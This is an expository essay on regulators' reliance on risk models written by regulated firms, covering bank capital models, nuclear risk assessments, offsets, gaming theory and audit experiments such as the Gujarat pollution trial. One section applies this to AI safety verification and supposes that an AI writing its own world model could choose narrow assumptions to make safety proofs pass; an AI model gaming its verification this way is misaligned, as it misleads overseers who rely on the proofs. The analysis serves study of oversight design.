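# Regulators' use of risk models written by the firms they regulate

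## Why regulators use risk models written by the firms they judge

In several industries, a regulator judges a firm using a risk model that the firm wrote. A risk model is a set of assumptions, data and calculations that estimates harm or loss, and the regulator uses the estimate to decide what the firm must do or may sell. Banks, nuclear plant operators, carmakers and developers of carbon offsets all work under some version of this arrangement, and each gains more from some estimates than from others.

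A bank that lends €10 million to a manufacturer for two and a half years has to fund part of the loan with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The amount depends on the probability of default (PD), the bank's own estimate of the chance that the manufacturer defaults within a year. *CRE30 IRB approach* allows a bank to use its own estimates if its supervisor approves. It is a standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree international rules. The bank puts the PD into a formula that the Committee wrote to get a risk weight. It multiplies the loan by this weight when it adds up the assets against which it must hold capital.

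The Basel Committee's *CRE99 Application guidance* lists a sample risk weight of 82.06% for a corporate loan of this length with a PD of 1.00%, on which the bank would lose 40% in a default. The loan then counts as about €8.2 million. At the 8% minimum capital ratio that the Basel Committee (2003) set out in its draft of the Basel II accord, the bank must hold roughly €656,000 of capital. If the bank puts the same manufacturer's PD at 0.50% instead, the risk weight falls to 61.88% and the capital to roughly €495,000. Changing that one number frees about €161,000 of capital, and few people outside the bank know enough about the manufacturer to dispute it.

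### What the regulator gains

Before regulators let banks use their own risk models, they tried one rule for everybody. Under the original Basel accord, they sorted assets into broad categories and set a flat capital requirement for each. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, liken this to a flat tax. A bank needed as much capital to lend to a safe company as to a risky one in the same category, and since the risky one paid more interest, the rule encouraged banks to lend to it. Finer categories help only a little. The standard method that the Basel Committee proposed in 2001 had five risk weights, from 0% to 150%, to cover every borrower.

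A finer rule requires information that the bank holds, such as payment records, company accounts and what the loan officer noticed on a visit. The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), which proposed the use of banks' own estimates, pointed out that banks had long sorted borrowers by internal ratings and that many had recently become better at putting numbers on them. The Committee also hoped that capital rules built on those ratings would encourage banks to keep improving them.

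Regulators also delegate because writing the models would take so much labour. Many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, according to Behn and colleagues, and all of them need constant recalibration. A supervisor that wrote these models would need something like a second risk department for every large bank. This is probably the strongest of the three reasons as an explanation of why regulators delegate, but it is the weakest justification for doing so, because a regulator without the people to write a model may also lack the people to check one.

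The Committee knew that banks stood to gain from the results of their own estimates. Its 2001 proposal required a bank that used its own estimates for one part of its loan book to extend them to all significant parts, so that it could not use them only where they saved capital. The Committee also set the formula itself. It refused to let banks use their own models of how losses across a whole portfolio move together, because it doubted the data and doubted that banks and supervisors could check whether the models were accurate enough for regulatory use. The Committee conceded in a footnote that these two problems mattered just as much for the ratings it was about to accept, but it believed that strict requirements on the ratings, together with the ban on portfolio models, would be enough.

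Regulators can delegate more or less of the risk modelling to firms, and they can take it back. In 2026 the US banking agencies proposed to abolish the calculation that the largest banks make with their own models and replace it with standardised requirements, as the law firm Holland & Knight reported in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026).

### Four versions of the arrangement

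In banking, an internal model is a risk model that a bank writes itself and its supervisor approves. The model sets part of the bank's required capital. Banks also use internal models in trading to compute value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. The supervisor checks a model against requirements that leave the bank many choices. Under the Basel Committee's *CRE36 IRB approach*, a bank must show that its system ranks borrowers sensibly and gives "reasonably accurate and consistent quantitative estimates of risk". The Committee adds that it does not intend to dictate the form of banks' risk management.

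Nuclear operators write a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates how often accidents will happen from the chances that a plant's equipment or staff will fail. An American operator might submit one to support a request to leave a backup diesel generator out of service for longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* describes how these assessments are checked. Engineering societies write a standard for them, independent peer reviewers compare the operator's work with that standard under guidance from the industry's trade body, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses both the standard and the review process. NRC staff can then concentrate on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns without reviewing the whole model in depth. In 2022 the NRC issued a similar trial guide for new reactor designs, where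 the assessment may describe an unbuilt plant.

Before a carmaker can sell a new type of vehicle, it needs type approval, a certificate based on tests of sample vehicles. The carmaker supplies inputs for these tests more than a model. It prepares the sample cars and provides figures such as the car's air and road resistance, which the laboratory uses to set the rollers the car runs on. In the European Union, a testing company runs or witnesses the tests, and a national authority grants the certificate. The carmaker usually chooses and pays the testing company. In the United States, carmakers test in their own laboratories, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeats some of the tests.

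Carbon offsets depend on the regulated party's model more than any of these. A developer who protects a forest sells credits for the emissions that the project prevented. Nobody can measure emissions that did not happen, so the developer estimates what emissions would have been without the project, called the baseline, and earns credits on the difference between the baseline and emissions with the project. The developer pays an auditor to compare the baseline with a published method, and a registry, often a private body, issues the credits. Here the firm gains from a high estimate, because a higher baseline means more credits to sell.

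### Error, gaming and falsification

A firm's model can turn out too favourable to the firm for three quite different reasons. A hypothetical bank that lends to restaurants can illustrate all three.

Suppose the bank merges with another, and the computer migration drops three years of the other bank's default records. The model's data now includes fewer defaults than occurred, so the PD comes out too low. This is an honest error, because nobody intended it and a different mistake could have pushed the PD up.

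Now suppose the records are complete, and the rules accept any default history of five years or more. A 15-year history includes a bad recession and gives a PD of 0.9%. A 10-year history leaves the recession out and gives 0.6%. Either can be defended, since the longer one covers a full cycle and the shorter one better reflects today's restaurants. The bank runs both and files the 10-year version because the lower PD lets it hold less capital. This is gaming, which means choosing a model or its inputs because they lower the regulatory burden, not because they are more accurate. The 10-year window is a permissible assumption, meaning a choice the rules allow whether or not it is the most accurate one.

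Finally, suppose the bank deletes 40 defaulted restaurants from the file before sending it to its supervisor. This is falsification, which covers reporting data or test results known to be untrue, or rigging a test.

Of these, gaming is the hardest to prove. An investigator who suspects falsification can look for the true record and compare it with the false one. A careful reader can find an error and reproduce it. A gamed model has no such faulty step. The modeller at the restaurant bank also had to decide which borrowers count as similar, how to treat one who paid late and then caught up, how to fill gaps in the accounts, and how much margin to add where data are thin. If each of these four choices and the choice of years lowers the estimate by 10%, a PD of 1.00% becomes 0.59%, and a supervisor who reviews the five choices one at a time will find each of them defensible.

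Whether a modelling choice counts as gaming depends on the firm's reason for it, and any evidence of that reason is in the firm's own files. The Basel Committee forbids banks to move borrowers between rating systems "inappropriately to minimise regulatory capital requirements", but to enforce this, a supervisor has to show that the bank intended it. The bank must document its rationale, but it writes that account itself. Some gaming may leave no written record. Behn and colleagues point out that model-based rules give a bank less reason to record a loan officer's unflattering impressions of a borrower, and that the complexity of the models makes such behaviour very difficult, perhaps impossible, for a regulator to detect.

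Comparing predicted with actual defaults gives the supervisor limited help. Suppose the bank has 200 restaurant borrowers and claims that each has a 0.5% probability of defaulting within a year, when the true probability is 1%. It would average two defaults a year, while its model predicts one. But if the claim were correct and the defaults independent, two or more would still occur in about 26% of years. The supervisor would need many years of data, or many more borrowers, to distinguish the excess from chance. Even a clear excess would show only that the model was wrong.

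The distinction between error and gaming is also less clear in practice than in these examples. If a firm investigates every result that costs it money but accepts those that save it money without checking, most of its errors will be in its favor, even if no one chose a wrong number on purpose. The effect on capital is the same as if the firm had gamed the model deliberately, but the regulator would find it hard to justify punishment.

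### A world model written by an AI system

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a way of certifying AI systems that has the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot give enough confidence in highly capable systems, because testers may miss the dangerous case. It proposes that, above some threshold of risk, developers be required to demonstrate safety to a standard at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's environment responds to its actions. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and may return a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

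For an AI system that designs drug molecules, the safety specification might limit how toxic a molecule may be. The world model would predict what each molecule does in the human body, and the verifier would try to prove that the system never proposes one over the limit. If the world model represents the liver incorrectly, the drug can still poison people even when the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds relative to the world model, and that somebody has to be able to trust that the model is correct. They show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a thousand per step and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Someone also has to estimate ε, which raises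 the question of whether that estimate can be trusted.

Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand, but they may not be able to do so for a system that deals with people, an economy or an ecosystem. One of the paper's suggestions is to have large language models write it, as a program that computes probabilities. The paper ranks world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. An AI-written model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The paper identifies predictive accuracy as the likely main difficulty with this method.

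A developer that wants to release a product, and whose own AI system writes the world model, is in the same position as a bank that writes its own risk model. The world model will contain many permissible assumptions. The paper suggests that it need not predict exactly what people do and can instead allow for a set of possible behaviours, each of which the verifier must check. Whoever writes the model decides how wide that set is, and a narrower set makes the proof easier. Training that rewarded an AI system for successful proofs could lead it to choose narrow sets even without a banker's motives, though this would need to be tested by experiment.

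Dalrymple and colleagues address a related objection, that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, but banks' models are also explicit, and supervisors still have to find the assumption that matters among thousands of parameters.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

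A single file seldom proves gaming, so most of the evidence is indirect, and what it can establish depends on how researchers gathered it. Economic theory can show when a firm would profit from biasing its model, and which penalties or rules would remove that profit, but not whether firms actually do it. Experiments can test this on a small scale. Researchers can randomly change who pays the checker, or how much freedom the modeller has, and measure the effect, though the result may not carry over to a large firm with legal advisers.

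Other studies compare a model's predictions with what happened later. Trading losses can be checked daily and vehicle exhaust can be tested on the road, so errors in those fields show up fairly quickly. For forest projects, researchers have to estimate the baseline from similar land without a project. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that past accidents provide little evidence about any one plant's estimate, so reviewers have to judge the analysis itself. All these comparisons measure the gap between prediction and outcome, but they can't show on their own whether it came from error, gaming or falsification.

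The best statistical evidence of gaming comes from cases where two firms estimate the same quantity and only one gains from a low estimate. For example, two banks may lend to the same company, but only one bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD) affects its capital requirement. If the estimates differ systematically, and differ more where there is more to gain, honest error is a poor explanation, although the pattern doesn't prove that any particular estimate was gamed.

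Official inquiries can provide evidence that statistics can't, because investigators can demand e-mails and ask staff why they made their choices. But inquiries mostly examine firms already in trouble, so they are a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. Supervisors' inspections cover many more firms, but the inspectors may be judging models that their own agency approved. For AI systems, the most direct evidence comes from tests in which a system writes a model, a specification or a safety analysis and researchers check the result against a known answer. Researchers can repeat these tests easily, which they can't do with a bank, but they can use them only on problems with known answers.

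## What theory predicts when a firm chooses the model that sets its own burden

Suppose a bank can save €10 million a year by understating its risk but will be fined €50 million if its supervisor finds out. If the chance of detection each year is p, understating earns the bank an average of 10 − 50p million euros a year, so it is profitable only if p is below 20%. At a 10% chance of detection, the bank expects to pay €5 million a year in fines and still gains €5 million. More generally, a firm that cares only about money will report honestly when p × F ≥ G, where F is the fine and G is the gain from understating.

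A regulator can therefore raise p, raise F or reduce G. Most of the theory concerns what goes wrong when it tries.

### Catching understatement without fining bad luck

The inequality assumes that the supervisor fines only guilty banks. In practice the supervisor sees how many borrowers defaulted, so it may fine an honest bank that has a bad year. The restaurant lender from the previous section reports a PD of 0.5% for each of its 200 borrowers. Suppose the supervisor fines it €50 million if defaults in a year reach a set number. The table compares an honest bank with one whose true PD is 1%. It again assumes that defaults are independent, and also that a bank honestly reporting 1% would face the same risk of an undeserved fine as one honestly reporting 0.5%.

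| Defaults that trigger the fine | Chance that the honest bank pays | Chance that the understating bank pays | Honest bank's average fine | Average profit from understating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 60% | €13.2m | −€6.6m |
| 3 or more | 8% | 32% | €4.0m | −€2.2m |
| 4 or more | 2% | 14% | €0.9m | +€3.8m |

The deterrent is the fine multiplied by how much more likely a bank is to incur it if it understates its risk. Fining a bank after two defaults deters understatement, but costs an honest bank more on average than a dishonest one saves. If the fine applies only after four defaults, an honest bank rarely incurs it, but understating becomes profitable. Doubling the fine to €100 million would restore the deterrent at four defaults and cost an honest bank only €1.9 million on average. Very large, rare fines therefore seem best, provided the bank can pay them.

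### Fines that a bank cannot pay

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put in. If the bank has €20 million of capital left when the supervisor discovers the understatement, a €50 million fine costs its owners only €20 million. The chance of detection needed to keep them honest then rises from 20% to 50%.

*Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) analyses a supervisor with limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. It proposes adding a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital relative to total assets, whatever their risk. With more of their own money in the bank, shareholders can pass fewer losses on to others, so they gain less from hidden risk. The supervisor can also take more from a bank it catches. In the example, raising the bank's remaining capital to €40 million lowers the chance of detection needed to deter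 dishonesty to 25%.

Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, concentrates on G. The supervisor in the paper can discourage optimistic models by auditing them, but audits are expensive, so it also makes required capital respond less to the risk that banks report. In the loan example from the previous section, halving the manufacturer's PD freed about €161,000 of capital. If the requirement moved only half as much, the bank would free about €80,000, and half the chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But required capital would then also reflect risk less accurately for honest banks. Colliard adds that a national supervisor may want different capital ratios from those set internationally and may then choose to tolerate biased models, so weak detection can be deliberate.

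An earlier draft, Colliard (2015), explains why fines work badly against rare disasters. The supervisor fines a bank when its losses would be very unlikely if its reported model were right. This works if the candidate models disagree about ordinary losses. But suppose two models agree about normal years, while one puts the chance of losing 30% of the loan book at one in a thousand and the other at one in fifty. The supervisor can tell them apart only after a loss of that size, and by then a bank that borrowed heavily based on the optimistic model will be bankrupt. The supervisor could promise to rescue only the failing banks that had reported cautiously. If it can't make that promise, it has to reward cautious reports or require every bank to hold so much capital that it can always punish them.

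The draft also argues that a leverage ratio can increase gaming. The ratio restricts the safest banks, because their risk-based requirements are lowest. When they lend less, interest rates rise, which gives riskier banks more reason to report an optimistic model that lets them lend more. Colliard attributes Blum's more favourable result to a set-up with only two types of bank and two sizes of loss. With two types, a leverage ratio and a less risk-sensitive requirement are equivalent.

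Both economists want capital to depend less on what the bank reports, but they disagree about whether a floor is a good way to do it. The answer depends on how much lending moves to riskier banks, which theory can't settle. Both also simplify the problem. Berardi and Marcelletti (2022) point out in *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements* that most models in this literature give the bank only one informational advantage, although a real bank can both know more about its risk than the supervisor and change that risk unobserved.

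### Letting the bank name its own limit

In July 1995 the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a scheme under which supervisors would not have had to judge trading models at all (Federal Register, 1995). *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) sets out the theory. At the start of a period the bank states the most its trading desk will lose, and that figure becomes its capital requirement for trading. If its loss L exceeds the committed capital C, it pays a fine of φ × (L − C), where the regulator sets the rate φ. A bank that commits €20 million and loses €26 million at a rate of 2 pays €12 million.

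A low commitment saves capital today but makes a fine more likely and larger. In effect, the bank has given the regulator a put option on its trading portfolio, a contract that pays out when the portfolio falls below a set value. The option costs the bank more when the portfolio is riskier and less when the commitment is higher. The bank can also use knowledge that no formal model contains, such as how quickly its traders could sell a position. Kupiec and O'Brien preferred this approach to approving models because, even under the most favourable conditions, statistical tests have a significant chance of missing a bad model.

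They tested the scheme on 12 simulated banks that differed only in the loans available to them. Without any capital rule, the banks together drew a subsidy of 69.0 units from underpriced deposit insurance by taking risks that the insurer would pay for. A fine rate of 1 cut the subsidy by 47.8 units, while the banks' total share value fell by only 22.1 units, or less than 4%. Raising the rate to 2 cut the subsidy by another 10.6 units, and raising it to 3 cut it by only 0.8 more.

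A minority of the banks kept gambling. They had modest loan books and plenty of insured deposits left to gamble with, and a bank that fails never pays the fine. High rates also overcharge sound banks and might discourage them from profitable trading for customers. The regulator could set a separate rate for each bank, but Kupiec and O'Brien concede that it would need to know each bank about as well as an insider does. They suggest lower rates for banks with more capital, which brings the scheme closer to Blum's.

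Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, object that the scheme fines shareholders, although managers decide how much risk to take and banks usually can't pay them a negative salary. If managers care only about money, shareholders can write contracts that pass the incentive on to them. If some also want to become stars, shareholders can restrain them only by giving up profit, so they won't restrain them fully. Daripa and Varotto propose probation instead. After a breach, the bank would spend several periods under a fixed rule that limits its risk. This would deter risk-loving managers, but only those who expect to stay.

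### What a bank chooses not to know

Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), in *Regulating a model*, show that more detection can backfire even if it costs nothing, because a bank also decides how much to find out. All the schemes above assume otherwise. In an example from the working-paper version, a bank owes $1 and holds $1 in cash plus other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that pays either $2 or nothing. Four equally likely states of the world determine both the project's prospects and the value of the bank's other assets. Shareholders can gain from a project that loses money overall, because the bank's creditors bear part of the loss.

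| State | Chance of success | Net value of the project | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −$0.20 | +$0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, a crude one that shows only whether it is state 1, or both. The regulator allows the project whenever its expected value is positive. If the regulator sees every model, building the detailed one gets the project approved only in state 4, which is worth $0.15 to shareholders on average. Building only the crude one gets it approved in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project's average value across those states is positive, and this is worth $0.185. So the bank builds only the crude model and invests in all three states.

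If the regulator promises not to look for other models, the bank builds both and shows the regulator only the crude one. It uses the detailed model privately to avoid state 3, where its shareholders would lose. The shareholders now gain $0.205, and the project's average net value rises from $0.05 to $0.10, so the regulator does better by making the promise.

Leitner and Yilmaz find that lighter monitoring helps only when the bank gains a moderate amount from information. Full monitoring is best when the bank gains a lot. If the bank owes only $0.80, for example, it builds the detailed model even under full monitoring, and the regulator can then block every bad investment. Full monitoring is also best when the bank gains so little that only very light monitoring would persuade it to collect any information. Fines for knowingly making bad investments can, like monitoring, discourage the bank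 from building a detailed model, since that model would be the evidence against it.

The result depends on the regulator keeping its promise not to look, and on the bank being able to do without the information. A large lender needs good estimates to price its loans, so the effect is probably weaker for those estimates than for analyses it doesn't need. Consistent with the result, Haselmann and his co-authors found that banks' risk models lost information when a central supervisor, which was tougher on large banks, took over from local ones. But the change also standardised banks' behaviour, which could have removed information even if no bank had decided to learn less.

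### When a coarse rule beats a refined one

A refined rule is worth having only if somebody enforces it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, compare a tax on a harmful activity with a ban. The tax is better in principle because it lets the activity continue where it is worth more than the harm, but a ban can be easier to enforce. To check whether a shop has evaded a tax on Sunday liquor sales, an inspector has to search its books in case it recorded them as Saturday sales. If Sunday sales are illegal, anyone who walks past can see that the shop is open.

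In their model an enforcer gains A from a conviction. It costs c to prove any violation in court, and a further K to discover that someone hasn't paid the tax. If A is 10, c is 4 and K is 8, the enforcer will pursue breaches of the ban, which cost 4 to prove, but not tax evasion, which costs 12 to discover and prove. The ban then works better than the tax, although it also stops some worthwhile sales. If A rises above 12, enforcing the tax becomes worthwhile and the tax is better again.

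The same reasoning supports a leverage ratio over a model-based requirement when audits are weak. A supervisor can check the ratio from the balance sheet, but it may have to rebuild the model to find a manipulated probability of default. But the leverage ratio brings back the flat-tax problem, because a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe one. Firms can also get around coarse rules. When Mexico limited its banks' foreign borrowing, they borrowed through complex swap contracts.

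Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), study a regulator that can learn only a limited amount about a firm's complex algorithm. They find that banning complex algorithms wastes accuracy if these predict much better than simple ones and the firm's interests are not too far from the regulator's. A regulator that allows them generally does better to ask how the algorithm behaves where the firm's interests differ from its own than to check a simplified explanation of its average behavior. A lender could pass a check of average behavior and still understate risk for the few borrowers where this saves the most capital.

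Even a model that nobody has altered can become unreliable once capital requirements depend on it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's observation in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. Suppose a model gives a group of possible borrowers a PD of 1%, when half of them have a true PD of 0.5% and half 1.5%. The model is right on average, but the riskier half pay more interest and require no more capital. The bank therefore lends only to them, and the model now understates the PD of the bank's loans by a third. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how fast or how far a particular model will drift.

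### Predictions that data can test

The detection inequality implies that understatement of risk should grow with the gain from it, so a bank short of capital should understate more than one with plenty. Understatement should also grow with discretion, because a bank with more permissible assumptions can lower its estimate without giving an auditor grounds to object. And it should be greater where detection is weak, as with corporate loans, which rarely default and whose outcomes supervisors can usually compare with forecasts only once a year.

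Colliard predicts that if banks choose models strategically, higher demand for loans, higher capital requirements and requirements that respond more to reported risk should each push more banks towards optimistic models. None of these changes should affect honest mistakes, so the predictions offer a sharper test of strategic choice. A simple comparison between banks can still mislead, because a bank short of capital may also lack good modellers. Behn and colleagues' study of German loans therefore compares loans that had moved to model-based rules with loans that had not yet moved.

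Blum and Colliard also make opposite predictions about what happens after a regulator introduces a leverage ratio. Blum predicts that banks will report their risk more honestly, while Colliard predicts that banks the ratio doesn't restrict will report lower risk and lend more.

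## Experiments on permissible choices and on who pays the checker

A firm can game a model only where the rules leave it a choice, so the scope for gaming depends on how far apart defensible analyses of the same data can be. Several research groups have measured this by giving many teams the same data and question. Other experiments have tested what happens when the person who checks a firm's figures no longer depends on that firm for work.

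### How far analysts with no stake disagree

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and included each player's record under every referee he had met. The teams had to decide which other influences to allow for, such as a player's position, and how to treat referees who give many cards. Their results can all be expressed as odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference and 1.5 means the odds of a red card are 50% higher for a player with very dark skin than for one with very light skin.

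The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to explain easily by chance, and nine didn't. The full range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise and 22 of the 29 lay between 1.10 and 1.48. Still, the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and they disagreed about whether there was an effect even after reading and criticising one another's methods.

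Silberzahn and colleagues then tried to explain why the teams' estimates differed. Teams with more statistical expertise varied about as much as the others, and team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data did not significantly predict their findings. The teams also rated one another's methods without knowing the results, and specialists later scored each method for seven possible statistical faults. Neither rating was related to the size of the estimate. This should worry a regulator, because these reviewers knew the data as well as the analysts did and still couldn't have picked out the unusual results by looking for poor methods.

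*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger project with 73 teams. The teams used survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They produced 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. About a quarter of the results showed a significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams drew 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

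The organisers recorded 107 features of the teams and their models that at least three teams shared, and used them to predict the results. The research design explained 2.6% of the variation and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. The organisers could not explain 95.2% of the variation, or 82.4% when they looked only at differences between teams. The results must follow from the analysts' choices, so they are not random. But a reviewer with a checklist of the main modelling choices might learn little from it about which way a result had moved.

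Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses rather than one. They had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, and immigration may affect support for policies on jobs and housing, for example, in different ways. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they meant to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point matters for regulation because a rule can define its question more tightly. A capital rule that states what counts as a default, and over what period, leaves less room for choice than a question about "support for social policies". The spread of results in this project therefore probably overstates a bank's freedom in estimating a PD, though it may be a fair guide to the freedom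 in setting a forest project's baseline, which is a more open question.

Review seems to have worked better in finance. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. According to CXO Advisory's *Science as Done by Humans*, which summarises a 2021 draft, the teams tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. A standard error measures the uncertainty from having only a sample of data. Menkveld and colleagues use "nonstandard error" for the additional uncertainty from differences between researchers. In the draft, the nonstandard error for one hypothesis, about how market efficiency had changed over time, was 1.6 times the standard error.

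The nonstandard errors were smaller among teams whose work was easier to reproduce or more highly rated, and they shrank when the organisers added rounds of peer review. This is more encouraging than the red-card project, where highly rated analyses varied as much as the others. Participants underestimated how much they would disagree. A supervisor who shares this overconfidence might assume that a carefully argued model is the only reasonable one.

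### What a firm could select from the spread

These analysts had nothing to gain from a particular answer. Breznau and colleagues promised authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the result, and the red-card teams knew that other analysts would see their work. The spread in their results therefore shows the range an interested party could choose from, but it doesn't show which results such a party does choose.

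Suppose a football league wanted to deny that its referees were biased. If it had hired one of the 29 teams that analysed the red-card data, chosen at random, it would have had a 31% chance of getting a report with no significant effect. If it had hired three teams and published only the report it liked best, the chance would have been 69%, and with five teams 87%, even though every published report would have been honest work. A firm with its own modellers can do the same thing more cheaply by running several versions of a model and filing one, and an AI agent could reduce the cost further.

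Small choices within a single model also compound, as they did for the restaurant bank. Suppose the operator of a storage tank must estimate the chance of a leak each year, and its most cautious estimate is 1.00%. The rules allow two options for each of five choices, and each lenient option lowers the estimate by 15%.

| Choice | Cautious option | Lenient option | Estimate after taking the lenient option |
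|---|---|---|---|
| Which tanks are comparable | All steel tanks | Steel tanks of similar age | 0.85% |
| Years of records | 20 | 10 | 0.72% |
| Smallest spill that counts as a leak | 100 litres | 500 litres | 0.61% |
| Sites with missing records | Assume more leaks than average | Assume the average | 0.52% |
| New leak alarm | No credit in its first year | Credit from installation | 0.44% |

Five choices that each lower the estimate by 15% reduce it to 44% of the original (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), without the operator entering any false figures. In practice the combined reduction may be smaller because the choices can overlap, for instance if most tanks of similar age have only ten years of records anyway.

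If an operator tossed a coin for each choice, its estimate would average 0.68%, and it would take all five lenient options once in 32 times. A regulator that receives a single file at 0.44% can't tell whether the operator made those choices by chance or picked them to lower the estimate. A regulator with files from 100 similar operators would expect about three at 0.44% by chance. If it received 30, it would have good evidence of selection, even though it couldn't prove anything against any one operator.

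It is harder to test whether analysts actually select results that suit them. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined the immigration project, whose participants had stated their views on immigration policy before they analysed the data. In the working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, they report that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and teams against it found more negative effects. Teams with strong views in either direction also used methods that their peers rated lower.

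However, Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers and found that the association depends on a coding error. The error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Until this dispute is settled, the project is weak evidence that preferences affect analysis. Even a firm result would concern political opinions, which may not influence a modeller the way a bonus or a capital saving does.

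### The audit trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who pays the checker comes from factory pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator.

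The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. But many auditors seem not to have done the work, since plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, or about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

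Duflo and colleagues studied the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories, and randomly placed 233 under new rules while the other 240 stayed under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.

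In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The 50% of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next 25% earned 40,000 and the least accurate 25% earned 35,000. Towards the end of that year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might do so.

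The colleges' repeat measurements showed that auditors under the old rules had been inventing results. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and put 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring.

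The table compares the two sets of rules across all pollutants. The figures are approximate because they are sums of Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| Share of pollution readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, in auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, in repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, in auditors' reports | 37% | 18% |
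| Just under the limit, in repeat measurements | 10% | 9% |

The excess of passing results in auditors' reports fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to 5. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed too many readings just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where they had random assignments and independent pay. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

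About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

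A truthful report could have serious consequences for these plants. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them. Better audits would probably change behaviour less in a field where the regulator seldom acts on their findings.

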